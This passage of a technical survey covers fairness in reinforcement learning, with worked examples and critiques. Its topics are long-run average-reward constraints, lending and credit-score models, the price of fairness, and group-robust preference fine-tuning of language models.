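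Siddique and colleagues also argue for policies that remember past rewards. Suppose two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the system can now add $(0,10)$ or $(5,5)$. Welfare is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the better-off user. If the system ignores past rewards, $(5,5)$ looks better, with a welfare of 5 against 2. Including past rewards makes $(0,10)$ the better choice, with a welfare of 10 against 7.

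Their theorem shows only that some policy with memory is at least as good as the best policy without it, which is less than this example suggests. The result holds because a policy with memory can ignore the past. For the welfare of expected returns, Cousins and colleagues cite a stronger result in the other direction, that from any given starting state some randomised policy without memory is optimal. Memory can improve welfare when one measures welfare in each run or rules out randomisation.

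The experiments cover the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the collection of three kinds of resources, and advertising for seven products. In all three, the new methods had higher Gini welfare than methods that weren't designed to maximise it. Higher Gini welfare doesn't always mean a smaller gap, though. In the resource task, the randomised version had the highest welfare but more variation between resources than the other two new versions, because it collected more overall.

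### The worst-off group in language-model training

Developers face the same choice when they fine-tune a language model on human preferences and users disagree about what makes a good answer. The usual method fits one reward model to everybody's choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested such a model on two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, it predicted the first group's choices 67 per cent of the time and the second's 70 per cent. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, so its predictions for the minority were worse than chance.

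Their method sorts annotators into groups by how well different reward models predict their choices, and fits one reward model $r_u$ to each group. It then trains the language model to solve

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response, and the last term penalises drift from the original model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model in its favour.

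In one comparison with a seven-billion-parameter model, GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 57.5 per cent of cases by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. With a single reward model, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent when the first group was ten times as large as the second, and 56 and 52 per cent when the groups were equal. The comparison with equal groups is fairer, because Chakraborty and colleagues fitted their own reward models to equal groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, the eight-point difference for the second group could easily be due to chance.

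*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on recorded choices. The basic version minimises the loss of the group whose choices the model fits worst. Since this can harm average performance, another version minimises

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the loss for group $g$, $\mu_g$ is its weight and $\chi$ is between 0 and 1. With losses of 0.4 and 0.8, equal weights and $\chi=0.5$, the total is 0.7. Lowering the larger loss by 0.1 reduces it by 0.075, and lowering the smaller one by 0.1 reduces it by 0.025. The method improves the fit for the worst group but bounds neither the gap in losses nor the gap in expected reward.

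Fitting separate reward models has a weakness, because maximising the lowest reward can't help a group much if the estimate of its reward is bad. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a film-review experiment in which the majority prefers positive reviews and the minority prefers short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when the minority made up less than about 20 per cent of the data.

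To fix this, they write each group's reward parameters as $\theta_u=Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ describes traits that all groups may value, and $w_u$ records how much group $u$ values each. If the reward depends on 4,000 features of a response and there are eight traits, a separate model has to estimate 4,000 numbers from the minority's choices alone. The shared model has only eight weights specific to the minority, and it can learn the traits from everyone's choices. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 per cent. The gain depends on the groups valuing some of the same traits. If the minority values a trait that hardly anyone else does, the majority's data contain little information about it.

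Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra data needed to maximise the minimum instead of an average. The bound grows like $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by 16.

Both MaxMin-RLHF and the shared model aim to raise the lowest expected reward, and neither limits the gap between groups. Both also have trouble identifying the worst-off group, because the standard model of preferences depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses. Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can make another group the worst off. Measuring each group's improvement over the original language model would remove the arbitrary constant, though the groups' rewards might still be in different units.

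The 2026 method of Choi and colleagues keeps the gap between groups in how well the reward model agrees with recorded choices within a set tolerance. Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, found that bias in a reward model can carry over into the language model trained on it, which is a reason to correct the reward model first. Limiting the gap in expected reward would require a further constraint during fine-tuning. A language model could satisfy that constraint by giving the majority worse answers, just as the bank in the example could satisfy parity by refusing everyone.

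## Fairness in the long-run average reward

If parity applies to each group's long-run average individual reward, a lender can refuse everyone in group B for a hundred years, then approve everyone in both groups forever, and still be exactly fair, because any finite number of steps has no effect on the limit. Discounting has the opposite fault of giving little weight to the distant future. The earlier lender that treated both groups alike for 22 years and then lent only to A stayed within a tolerance of 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$, but its long-run average gap is 1, the largest possible.

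Dropping the discount can also hide a harm completely. In the example where borrowers who default permanently lose their good standing, a lender that approves everyone in good standing makes an average of five loans to each member of A and 2.5 to each member of B. Everyone eventually defaults, so the long-run average lending rate is zero in both groups and the discounted gap of 0.14 disappears. The long-run average makes more sense when the state describes something that continues as its members change, such as a workforce or a population's mix of credit scores.

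### Which states people can reach

A long-run average depends on where people end up. A recurrent class is a set of states that people never leave under a given policy, and in which they keep returning to every state. Many theorems about average reward assume that the process is unichain, meaning that every deterministic policy has only one recurrent class. Weak communication is a looser assumption, which requires some policy to lead from any state to any other, except for states that people eventually leave for good under every policy.

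If nobody changes group, a process that includes both groups satisfies neither assumption. Members of A never reach B's states, so every policy has at least one recurrent class for each group. The assumptions can hold only within each group.

This affects the linear program. For a unichain process, the long-run shares of time $x(s,a)$ satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1.$$

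Unlike the discounted flow equations, the average-reward ones don't include the starting distribution, so with fixed groups the program's solution can have the wrong group sizes. Suppose each group is half the population. A solution could give A a share of 40 per cent, all with loans, and B a share of 60 per cent, two thirds of them with loans. Dividing each group's loan total of 0.4 by its true share of 0.5 gives 0.8 for both groups, although the lending rates are 100 and 67 per cent. Replacing the last equation with one for each group, which sets the group's share in the solution to its true share $p_z$, fixes this.

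### Starting states and the loss from discounting

In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) compare the two criteria for users who share a single process, such as drivers on the four roads at a junction. They maximise the generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to lower returns.

With discounting, the best policy can depend on the starting state. In a three-state example, the weights are 5/9 and 4/9, and the first two states each offer the actions "up" and "down". The best policy from the first state chooses "up" in both, but the best policy from the second state chooses "down" there.

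The following rewards have the same effect. Moving from the first state to the second gives user 1 nine units. In the second state, "up" gives user 2 nine units, while "down" gives user 1 four and user 2 five. Evaluated from the first state at $\gamma=0.9$, "up" is better, with a welfare of 8.5 against 8.1, because it offsets the nine units user 1 receives for the move. Evaluated from the second state, which leaves out those nine units, "down" is better, with a welfare of 4.4 against 4. A system that recalculated its policy at the second state would therefore switch from "up" to "down".

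Siddique and colleagues state that in any weakly communicating process, some optimal stationary policy has the same average rewards from every starting state. Under such a policy, a head start does not affect the long-run average. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities in a given state at every step.

Since most learning algorithms use discounting, they also bound the average welfare lost by using a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards:

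$$\text{loss}\le\bar R\,(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\gamma-(1-\gamma)\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_\gamma}{\gamma-(1-\gamma)\sigma_\gamma}\right).$$

$\bar R$ is the largest norm of the reward matrix under any policy, and it can be as large as the sum of one user's rewards over all states. $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_\gamma$ measure how slowly the average-optimal and discounted-optimal policies settle into their long-run behaviour. A value of 10 roughly means that deviations shrink by a tenth at each step.

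With ten states, rewards of up to 1, and $\bar R=10$ and $\sigma=10$ for both policies, the bound is 2.2 at $\gamma=0.99$, which exceeds the largest possible loss. It falls to 0.20 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.02 at $\gamma=0.9999$. The bound requires $\gamma$ to exceed $\sigma/(\sigma+1)$, which is 0.91 here, so there is no bound at $\gamma=0.9$.

The proof treats $\sigma$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of a certain matrix, as equal to that matrix's norm. The two are equal for symmetric matrices, but in general the norm can be larger, so a safe version of the bound would use the norm.

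In a traffic simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.99999 hardly changed the welfare that one of Siddique and colleagues' algorithms achieved. They suggest that 0.99 is enough in practice except in processes with a difficult structure. The traffic result may not apply to lending, though, because a borrower may take years to recover from a default, while a junction recovers from a queue quickly.

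### A best value that no stationary policy attains

When rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal fair policy exists whenever a fair policy does. This is not guaranteed for long-run average reward if the policy must be stationary.

Suppose group A's average individual reward is always 1/2. Everyone in group B starts in state X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the only other state, Y, gives 0. At each step the bank can leave a person in place or pay 1 to move them to the other state. If it moves people out of X with probability $p$ and out of Y with probability $q$, they spend a share $q/(p+q)$ of their time in X. To match group A, this share must be 1/2, so $p$ and $q$ must be equal and positive, and the bank then pays $p$ per step on average.

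The bank can make this cost arbitrarily small but never zero. At $p=q=0$, everyone stays in X, B's average is 1 and the gap is 1/2. Allowing a tolerance below 1/2 doesn't bring the cost to zero, because the bank must still keep moving people back and forth.

A policy that changes over time can reach a long-run average cost of zero. The bank could keep each person in X for one step, then in Y for one, X for two, Y for two, and so on. After 10,100 steps it has made about 200 moves, at a cost of 0.02 per step, and this figure keeps falling towards zero. The person's share of time in X tends to 1/2. The stays must not grow too fast, because if each were twice as long as the last, the share would keep swinging between about one third and two thirds and have no limit.

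The bank could also toss a coin for each person at the first step, move half of them to Y, and then leave everyone in place. The average cost is again zero and the group's average reward is again 1/2. But half the members receive 1 at every step and the other half receive nothing, whereas every member averages 1/2 under the first schedule.

A stationary policy with a small $p$ is nearly optimal but takes a long time to become fair. With $p=0.001$, B's average over the first 1,000 steps is still about 0.72.

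This conflicts with another lemma in Siddique and colleagues' paper, which states that some stationary policy is always optimal for their problem. A small change to the example gives a counterexample under their objective. Let user 1 receive 1 for each step spent staying in X, let user 2 receive 1 for each step spent staying in Y, and let moves give no reward. A stationary policy that keeps moving spends a fixed fraction of its steps without reward, so its Gini welfare is below 1/2. A stationary policy that eventually stops moving gives one user an average reward of 0, and its welfare is also below 1/2 because the better-off user has the smaller weight. Alternating between X and Y with ever longer stays gives each user an average of 1/2, so the welfare is 1/2.

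Each state is reachable from the other, so this process is also a counterexample to the lemma about starting states. A stationary policy is enough for discounted rewards, as claimed. For average rewards, the proof relies on the result that, with a single reward, some stationary policy does at least as well as any given policy. The proof then extends this result to several rewards at once, which fails here because no stationary policy gives both users 1/2.

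Discounting doesn't solve the problem, even with $\gamma$ close to 1. Suppose the constraint in the version with the bank applies to normalised discounted returns. The exactly fair policy that costs the bank least then moves people out of X with probability $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step (about 1 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$) and never moves them back. Everyone ends up in Y, so B's long-run average is 0 and the gap is 1/2. The same happens at every discount factor between 1/2 and 1, although the bank's cost approaches the correct value of zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

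Altman, Tidball and colleagues (2000) study this limit for constrained problems with several recurrent classes and prove that the optimal values are continuous. In this example the values converge, but the policies that achieve them are unfair under the average criterion because of the slow settling. For these policies $\sigma/(\sigma+1)$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition for Siddique and colleagues' bound fails at every $\gamma$.

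### When a stationary policy is enough

Kallenberg (1983) showed in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* that constrained average-reward problems may have no stationary optimal policy. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* describes the optimal policy in the general case as randomised and nonstationary.

A best policy still exists if it may change over time and some policy meets the constraints. Kallenberg finds its value with a linear program that adds a second set of unknowns, $y(s,a)$, and a second set of equations:

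$$\sum_a x(s',a)+\sum_a y(s',a)-\sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=D(s')\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

The $y$ terms describe how people move from their starting states to the states where they settle. In the solution to the two-state example, half of B stays in X and half in Y, and $y=1/2$ for the move from X to Y, which corresponds to half the group moving once. If nobody changes group, adding up these equations within a group cancels the $y$ terms and leaves the group's total equal to $p_z$, as parity requires.

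One of Kallenberg's examples shows that stationary policies can fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount. Of the population, 4/16 start in state 1, 3/16 in state 2 and 9/16 in state 3. People in state 1 move to state 2 or state 3, and people in state 3 can stay or move to state 2, which nobody leaves. The aim is to maximize the long-run share of people in state 2 without exceeding 1/2. If a stationary policy gives people in state 3 any chance of moving to state 2, everyone eventually ends up there, which breaks the limit. If it gives them no chance, at most 7/16 of the population ends up in state 2. The best policy reaches exactly 1/2 by sending everyone in state 1 and one ninth of the people in state 3 to state 2 at the first step, then keeping everyone else in state 3.

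Kallenberg's general method for constructing such a policy has to examine every deterministic policy. A problem with 20 states and two actions has more than a million of them, and Kallenberg considers the method impractical. A simpler procedure found an optimal stationary policy in all of the 400 test problems that had one.

The unichain condition guarantees that a stationary optimum exists whenever some policy meets the constraints. With fixed groups, it's enough for the condition to hold within each group. The policy recovered from $x$ then has only one possible long-run distribution in each group, which must be the one in the program's solution. The two-state example violates the condition because "never move anyone" makes X and Y separate recurrent classes. A less demanding check looks only at the policy the program produces. If that policy has one recurrent class in each group, it is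 optimal, even if other policies have more.

*Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* considers a stricter requirement, that the average cost in a run must stay within its limit with probability one. If any policy meets this requirement, stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The coin toss in the two-state example would fail this requirement if it applied to each person's average, because each person averages either 1 or 0.

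### Guaranteed shares of time

The average criterion also allows a fairness rule about states. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, require a process to spend at least a share $\rho_s$ of its time in each state $s$:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)\ge\rho_s.$$

One example is a server that runs jobs for several clients. To maximise revenue, it would always serve the highest-paying client first. To prevent this, the constraints require it to spend a minimum share of its time in states where the other clients have few jobs waiting. In another example, the state is the make-up of a company's workforce, and the company has to keep it diverse most of the time.

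These requirements can be impossible to meet. If the process moves to state 2 with probability $\alpha$ at every step regardless of the action, no policy can spend more than a share $\alpha$ of the time there. Ghalme and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the process to a random state. With $n$ states, this makes it possible to meet any set of minimum shares that are each below $1/n$. In the workforce example, if 60 of 100 possible workforces count as diverse, such minimums can guarantee diversity only for less than 60 per cent of the time. They also force the company to pass through every diverse workforce, although a single minimum on the total time spent in all 60 states would be enough.

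They assume that the process is ergodic under every policy, so it eventually mixes across all states. This assumption is plausible for a server or a workforce with constant turnover, but it rules out modeling individual borrowers with fixed groups, because a borrower in group A never visits group B's states.

If the learner can sample the next state after any state and action it chooses, the number of samples it needs is of order

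$$\frac{n\,m\,t_{\text{mix}}^2\,(1+d_\rho)^2\log(nm)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad d_\rho=\max_s\frac{n}{1-n\rho_s}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions, $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the time the slowest policy takes to get close to its long-run distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. In expectation, the resulting policy earns within $3\varepsilon$ of the optimum and spends at least a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)\rho_s$ of its time in each state $s$. For ten states, two actions, a mixing time of 10 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 260 million samples when every $\rho_s$ is 5 per cent, and about 6 billion when every $\rho_s$ is 9 per cent.

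In a simulation with three states, the optimal policy without the fairness constraint earned 0.526 per step and spent 9 per cent of its time in the third state. When the required share of time in that state was 25 per cent, the learner approached both this share and the highest reward possible under the constraint. Its reward exceeded this maximum for part of the run because its policy was only approximately fair.

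### Steering a population to a fair state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a fixed lending policy under which credit scores settle into a fair distribution whatever they are at the start. Let $\mu^z$ be the long-run distribution of scores in group $z$, and $P^z_\pi$ the matrix of probabilities of moving between scores under policy $\pi$. They require

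$$\mu^z=\mu^zP^z_\pi\quad\text{for each group } z,$$

together with any fairness condition on these distributions, such as equal average repayment rates. To ensure convergence, people must be able to get from any score to any other, and must not move between scores in a fixed cycle. Rateike and colleagues apply these conditions to each group separately, so fixed group membership is no obstacle. Permanent default would still violate them.

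As printed, the paper's test for the first condition requires the entries of a sum of matrices to be at least zero, which always holds because the entries are sums of probabilities. The entries have to be strictly positive. But a strict inequality can leave the problem without a best policy, as in the two-state example, so in practice every entry should be required to be at least some small positive number.

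They also describe the problem as linear when there are finitely many scores, but it isn't linear in the policy, because approval rates multiply a distribution that depends on them. Their solver starts from a policy that approves everyone with probability one half, and it may stop at a local optimum. For profit and demographic parity, a linear program in the shares $x$ would avoid that risk. Equality of opportunity would remain non-linear, because it compares ratios whose denominators depend on the policy.

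The test used American credit scores sorted into four bands, with invented rules for how scores change. A repaid loan earned the lender 0.2 and a default cost it 0.8. From ten random starting distributions, the scores converged to the same long-run distribution. Measured by equality of opportunity, the long-term policy ended about as fair as retraining a fair classifier at every step, and it earned only slightly less than a policy that ignored fairness. The retrained classifier achieved fairness by approving everyone. The comparison favours the long-term policy because the method computed that policy from the assumed dynamics.

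In another test, a policy designed to maximise repayment ability was fairer than the equal-opportunity policy for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair. If a step is a year, 40 steps cover most of a borrower's adult life. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the period before convergence can bring its own unfairness.

They argue that if no fair stationary distribution exists, changing the policy over time won't help. This is true of the equation for $\mu^z$ alone, since any policy that holds a population in a constant state must satisfy it, but not of the full problem with its convergence conditions. In Kallenberg's three-state example, no stationary policy can split the population evenly between states 2 and 3, but a single adjustment at the first step can, and the population then stays evenly split.

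### Waiting for the process to settle

Wen and colleagues use long-run behaviour to deal with an unknown starting distribution. Their lender knows the transition probabilities but not how credit records are distributed, and it can't restart the process. It begins with the conservative policy described earlier, which is fair for any distribution. Once the population is close to that policy's long-run distribution, the lender treats the long-run distribution as the starting distribution and computes the best policy with an estimated discounted gap of at most $\epsilon/2$. Wen and colleagues prove that the true gap is at most $\epsilon$, and that the return from that point on is within $\epsilon$ of that of the best policy with tolerance $\epsilon/4$.

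The wait can be long. With $|S|$ states and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the share of people in each state must be within

$$\epsilon_0=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{8\,|S|\,R_{\max}}$$

of its long-run value. For 20 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and rewards of at most 1, this is about 0.00006. If deviations shrink by a tenth per step, the lender has to wait about 92 steps. Wen and colleagues point out that the initial policy may meanwhile have moved the population into a worse state than the best policy would have, so they can't bound the loss compared with acting optimally from the start.

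Fixed groups also make the theorem's assumptions inconsistent. Its mixing condition requires the initial policy to lead to the same distribution from every starting point, but the linear program that computes the second policy requires that nobody change group. With two groups, these requirements conflict because a population that starts entirely in group A stays there. Applying the mixing condition within each group repairs the argument, provided the lender knows the group sizes. The repaired argument still doesn't cover Wen and colleagues' own loan process, in which repayments and defaults accumulate indefinitely, so credit records never settle into a stable distribution.

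If the transition probabilities are also unknown, the lender has to learn during one unbroken run. Under the $\sqrt T$ bound of Yu, Bae and Lee, the average violation tends to zero, but reducing the bound on that average to a tenth requires a run about a hundred times as long.

No learner can achieve this in every process. Suppose the first decision sends a person permanently to one of two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with none, and the learner doesn't know which is which. After a wrong choice, the learner loses a reward of 1 at every later step, so regret grows in proportion to $T$. Bounds of this kind require assuming that mistakes are reversible. With fixed groups, the learner also needs at least one run for each group, because a run that starts in A never produces data about B.

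## What fairness costs the decision-maker

The price of fairness is the share of its best achievable utility that a decision-maker loses by meeting a fairness constraint:

$$\text{price}=1-\frac{\text{utility of the best fair policy}}{\text{utility of the best policy}}.$$

In the earlier lending example, the bank earned 0.5 without a constraint. Exact parity cut this to 0.35, a 30 per cent reduction, when a first loan to group B lost 12, and to 0 when it lost 30. In the loan simulation of Wen and colleagues, the constraint barely reduced the bank's reward.

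*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011), the source of the term, measured the total utility lost when resources are divided fairly among several parties. The loss fell on the people fairness was meant to serve. The same happened in La Malfa and colleagues' berry game, where fast and slow players both gave up about half their rewards. A lender's price of fairness includes only the lender's lost profit, so it can be zero when applicants do badly and high when they do well.

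Jabbari and Wang find that the maximum price of fairness across a class of lending problems can be close to 100 per cent when the lender acts once. They argue that this maximum nearly disappears when the lender acts many times.

### A constraint on scores

Their model is the credit-score model of Liu and colleagues, in which refusing a loan changes neither the lender's profit nor the applicant's score. An applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $p(x)$, which rises with the score. The lender earns $U^+$ if the borrower repays and $U^-$ (a negative number) if the borrower defaults. Applicants fall into four categories, depending on whether the lender's expected profit on a loan is positive or negative and whether the borrower's score is expected to rise or fall.

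| | Loan raises the expected score | Loan lowers the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan makes money | 1: profitable and improving | 2: extractive |
| Loan loses money | 3: investment | 4: unprofitable and degrading |

Suppose a repayment earns the lender 2 and adds 2 points to the applicant's score, while a default loses the lender 14 and subtracts 2 points. On average, a loan then makes money if the chance of repayment is above 87.5 per cent and raises the applicant's score if it is above 50 per cent. Applicants between the two thresholds are in category 3, because lending to them raises their scores but loses money. Jabbari and Wang assume that the threshold for making money is at least as high as the threshold for raising scores, so no applicants fall into category 2, where loans would make money but lower scores.

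One fairness constraint for lending limits the gap between the groups' mean scores after the loans to a tolerance $\alpha$. Return parity instead compares what the groups have received, such as loans. The constraint is meant to make lenders invest in the group with lower scores, but a lender can also comply by withholding loans that would have raised the other group's scores.

### One round of lending

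Without the constraint, the lender approves exactly the people in category 1. Jabbari and Wang state that, under the constraint, some optimal fair policy uses a score threshold for each group, possibly with a lottery at the threshold. The proof shifts loans from lower-scoring to higher-scoring members of a group. One step treats refusing someone in category 4 as lowering the group's mean score, but a refusal avoids an expected fall in that score.

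The error matters if the lender needs to bring group A's mean score down. Suppose a repayment earns the lender 1 and adds 10 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the lender 2 and subtracts 10 points. Everyone in B has a score of 65 and an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Half of A has a score of 90 and a 90 per cent chance, and the other half has a score of 60 and a 20 per cent chance. The groups are equally large, with means of 75 for A and 65 for B, and the means may differ by at most 3. Lending to all of B raises its mean to 71, so A's has to fall to 74. The best fair policy refuses everyone in A with a score of 90 and lends to a third of those with a score of 60, because most of them will default and lower A's mean. No threshold policy can refuse the higher scorers in A while lending to the lower ones. Forbidding loans to category 4, as Jabbari and Wang do in their later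 results, rules out such policies and makes the threshold result correct.

A simplified version of their worst case shows why the price can be so high. Everyone in A has a score of 60 and is certain to repay. Everyone in B has a score of 59 and an even chance of repaying. A repayment earns the lender 1 and adds 20 points to the borrower's score, while a default loses 1.1 and subtracts 20 points. Lending to all of A would be most profitable, but it would raise A's mean score to 80. Loans to B can't close the gap, because on average they leave scores unchanged. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lender can approve only 5 per cent of A, so the price is 95 per cent. With a tolerance of 1 point, it can approve nobody in A, and the price is 100 per cent.

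The two groups' scores differ by only one point here, but their chances of repayment differ widely. Jabbari and Wang also claim that the price can be near 1 even when the two score distributions almost coincide. In their example, nearly everyone in both groups has the same very low score, in category 4, where the lender may not lend. Only a small share of each group, say 5 per cent, has the scores from the first example. But loans can then raise A's mean by at most 1 point, so a tolerance of 2 costs the lender nothing. A price of 95 per cent requires a tolerance of 0.1. The price therefore approaches 1 only if the tolerance is small compared with the share of people who differ.

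They also give conditions that limit the price, but even in the most favourable case the limit is no lower than 87.5 per cent.

The one-round experiments use synthetic scores and the American credit scores of white and Black borrowers. In the synthetic data, the constraint stopped costing the lender anything at a stricter tolerance than in the credit data. The synthetic groups start 20 points apart and a repayment adds 2 points, so one round of loans can't bring the gap below 18 by raising group B's scores alone. Such a short horizon makes a constraint on mean scores look harsh or even impossible to meet.

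### Many rounds and the investment policies

Over $T$ rounds, the lender maximises its total undiscounted profit, and the constraint applies only to the scores at the end. In categories 1 and 3, each loan raises the borrower's expected score. Scores are capped, so members of both groups who keep borrowing should eventually gather at the maximum score. The lender loses money on category 3 at first, but that loss is finite, while the profit from borrowers with top scores keeps growing.

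This argument can fail because a promising borrower may default through bad luck and drop into category 4. Jabbari and Wang handle this in two ways.

Their first investment policy lends to everyone in categories 1 and 3 until they default, and never lends to a defaulter again. They assume that each repayment cuts a borrower's chance of default to a third or less, and that people with the maximum score always repay. If the chance of default starts at $q$ or below, the expected share of borrowers who ever default is at most

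$$q\left(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\dots\right)=1.5\,q.$$

Everyone else reaches the top. If this takes $T_0$ rounds and a loan to someone with the maximum score earns $U^*$, the proof bounds the price by roughly

$$\frac{T_0}{T}\left(1+\frac{U^+-U^-}{U^*}\right)$$

plus a term proportional to $q$. With the stakes of 2 and 14 from above and $T_0=20$, the first part is 180 per cent after 100 rounds, which rules nothing out, and 1.8 per cent after 10,000.

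The theorem also requires very reliable borrowers. Suppose A's lead from people in categories 1 and 3 is more than $\beta$ points. Everyone in these categories must then have a chance of default of at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the maximum score and $N$ is a large constant. With $\beta=10$, $x_{\max}=100$ and $N=100$, this is 0.1 per cent. A borrower who repays 99.9 per cent of the time belongs to category 3 only if a default costs the lender about 1,000 times what a repayment earns. With a more ordinary ratio of loss to gain, category 3 is empty, so the "investment" policy makes only loans that are immediately profitable. The theorem also rules out scores with a middling chance of repayment. If loans raise scores whenever the chance of repayment $p(x)$ is above 50 per cent, $p(x)$ has to jump from below 50 to at least 99.9 per cent between neighbouring scores.

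More seriously, the theorem is false when the groups have different shares of people in category 4. The final gap in the proof is based only on those people's scores, but the group with fewer of them also has more people at the maximum.

Suppose 90 per cent of A has a score of 80, 60 per cent of B has a score of 90, and everyone else has a score of 0 and is in category 4. The means are 72 and 54. The investment policy raises them to about 90 and 60, so the gap grows from 18 to 30. With $\beta=10$, the theorem implies a gap below 13, and a price of fairness near zero for any tolerance of at least 10. But no policy that avoids category 4 can meet a tolerance of 10, because A's mean is already 72 and B's can't exceed 60. With a tolerance of 15, the lender can bring only a sixth of A's eligible members to the top. If the groups are equally large, it has half as many profitable borrowers as it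 would have without the constraint, and the price is about 50 per cent.

The argument does hold if both groups have the same share of people in category 4. Even then, its guarantee of a small loss for the decision-maker covers only tolerances of at least $\beta$.

The second investment policy lends to everyone in categories 1 and 3 regardless of past defaults. The lender makes $m$ loans to each person between score updates, and the score moves by the average result, which reduces the effect of bad luck. For 100 rounds and score changes of plus or minus 2, $m$ has to be about 90. Jabbari and Wang prove that the gap then becomes as small as one likes and that the price falls to 0 in a long enough run.

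This theorem avoids the problem of unequal shares because it assumes that category 4 is empty. It requires the expected change in score to be a positive whole number at every score. If scores rise or fall by 2, only repayment chances of 75 and 100 per cent meet this requirement. In such a population, loans raise everyone's expected score, and the policy amounts to approving every application.

In both theorems, the price vanishes because a patient lender would choose nearly the same policy without a constraint. This is a reason for lenders to take a longer view, but we can infer little from it about the cost of a constraint that conflicts with long-run profit.

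### The simulation and the role of patience

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs. The groups' scores started around 90 and 70, and the chance of repayment rose linearly with the score, which violates the assumption that each repayment cuts the chance of default to a third. They compared a policy of investing in score growth with three others: one that maximised profit at each step, one that also limited the expected gap between the groups, and one that forced that gap to zero at every step. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than any of the other three.

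The experiment shows that the drift towards high scores doesn't depend on the theorem's strictest assumptions. It doesn't measure how much profit the decision-maker gives up for fairness, because none of the other three policies plans ahead. Measuring that would require a comparison with the most profitable policy over all 100 steps. The experiment also couldn't reveal the error about unequal shares, because almost nobody in the simulated population has a score low enough for category 4.

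The published parameters also seem to contain a mistake. With them, a default costs the lender 2 and lowers the borrower's score by 14 points. These values contradict the assumption that category 2 is empty, and they imply that loans would lower the scores of nearly everyone in B. Swapping the two numbers fixes both problems and gives the stakes used above.

With those stakes, the first loan to a borrower with a score of 70 loses 2.8 on average. If the score follows its expected path, the lender loses about 26 over the first 16 rounds but is about 133 ahead after 100. At a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, however, the relationship is worth about $-14$, even if it lasts forever. A lender that discounts at this rate would refuse the borrower unless a constraint required the loan, and the price of fairness would remain however long the run.

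### Whether earlier methods lack guarantees

Jabbari and Wang say that some earlier long-term fairness methods "lack theoretical guarantees for optimal fair policies", citing work by Hu and Zhang and by Wen and colleagues. This is true of Hu and Zhang, who analyse whether repeated retraining converges, since a stable model need not be the best one. It is wrong about Wen and colleagues. When there are finitely many states and nobody changes group, their linear program finds the best fair policy exactly. Solving it with and without the parity constraint shows exactly how much the decision-maker loses to the constraint in that process, and repeating this for different tolerances traces the entire trade-off.

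The linear program doesn't give a general description of the best policy. For two groups, the best policy needs to randomize in at most one state, but we don't know when it takes a simple form, such as a threshold for each group, in a realistic model of lending over many rounds. The program also doesn't give a bound on the return lost to fairness before anyone has estimated the dynamics.

The new results mostly leave this gap open, because constraints on scores and on returns can reduce the decision-maker's profit by very different amounts. In the example with scores of 60 and 59, a lender can satisfy return parity in loans by approving everyone. It loses 0.05 on each loan to B and earns 1 on each loan to A, so its profit falls by at most 5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more under the score constraint.

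The order can also reverse. Suppose everyone in B is certain to default and a repayment adds only 2 points. Lending to all of A and none of B leaves a gap of 3 points, so a tolerance of 3 costs the lender nothing. Exact return parity would require equal lending rates. Each loan to B loses 1.1 and each loan to A earns 1, so the lender would refuse everyone and lose 100 per cent of its profit.

If category 4 is empty, the second investment policy approves everyone, so lending rates are equal from the first round and the price of return parity in loans also tends to zero for a patient lender. A bound for other populations would need other assumptions about the dynamics, because without any, the price can be 100 per cent. Until someone finds such a bound, one has to compute or measure the price case by case.

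### When decisions change the trade-off

Organisations often estimate the cost of fairness from historical data, before the new policy has affected anyone. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the estimate still holds afterwards. Their lender sets a score threshold for each group to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L+\lambda F,$$

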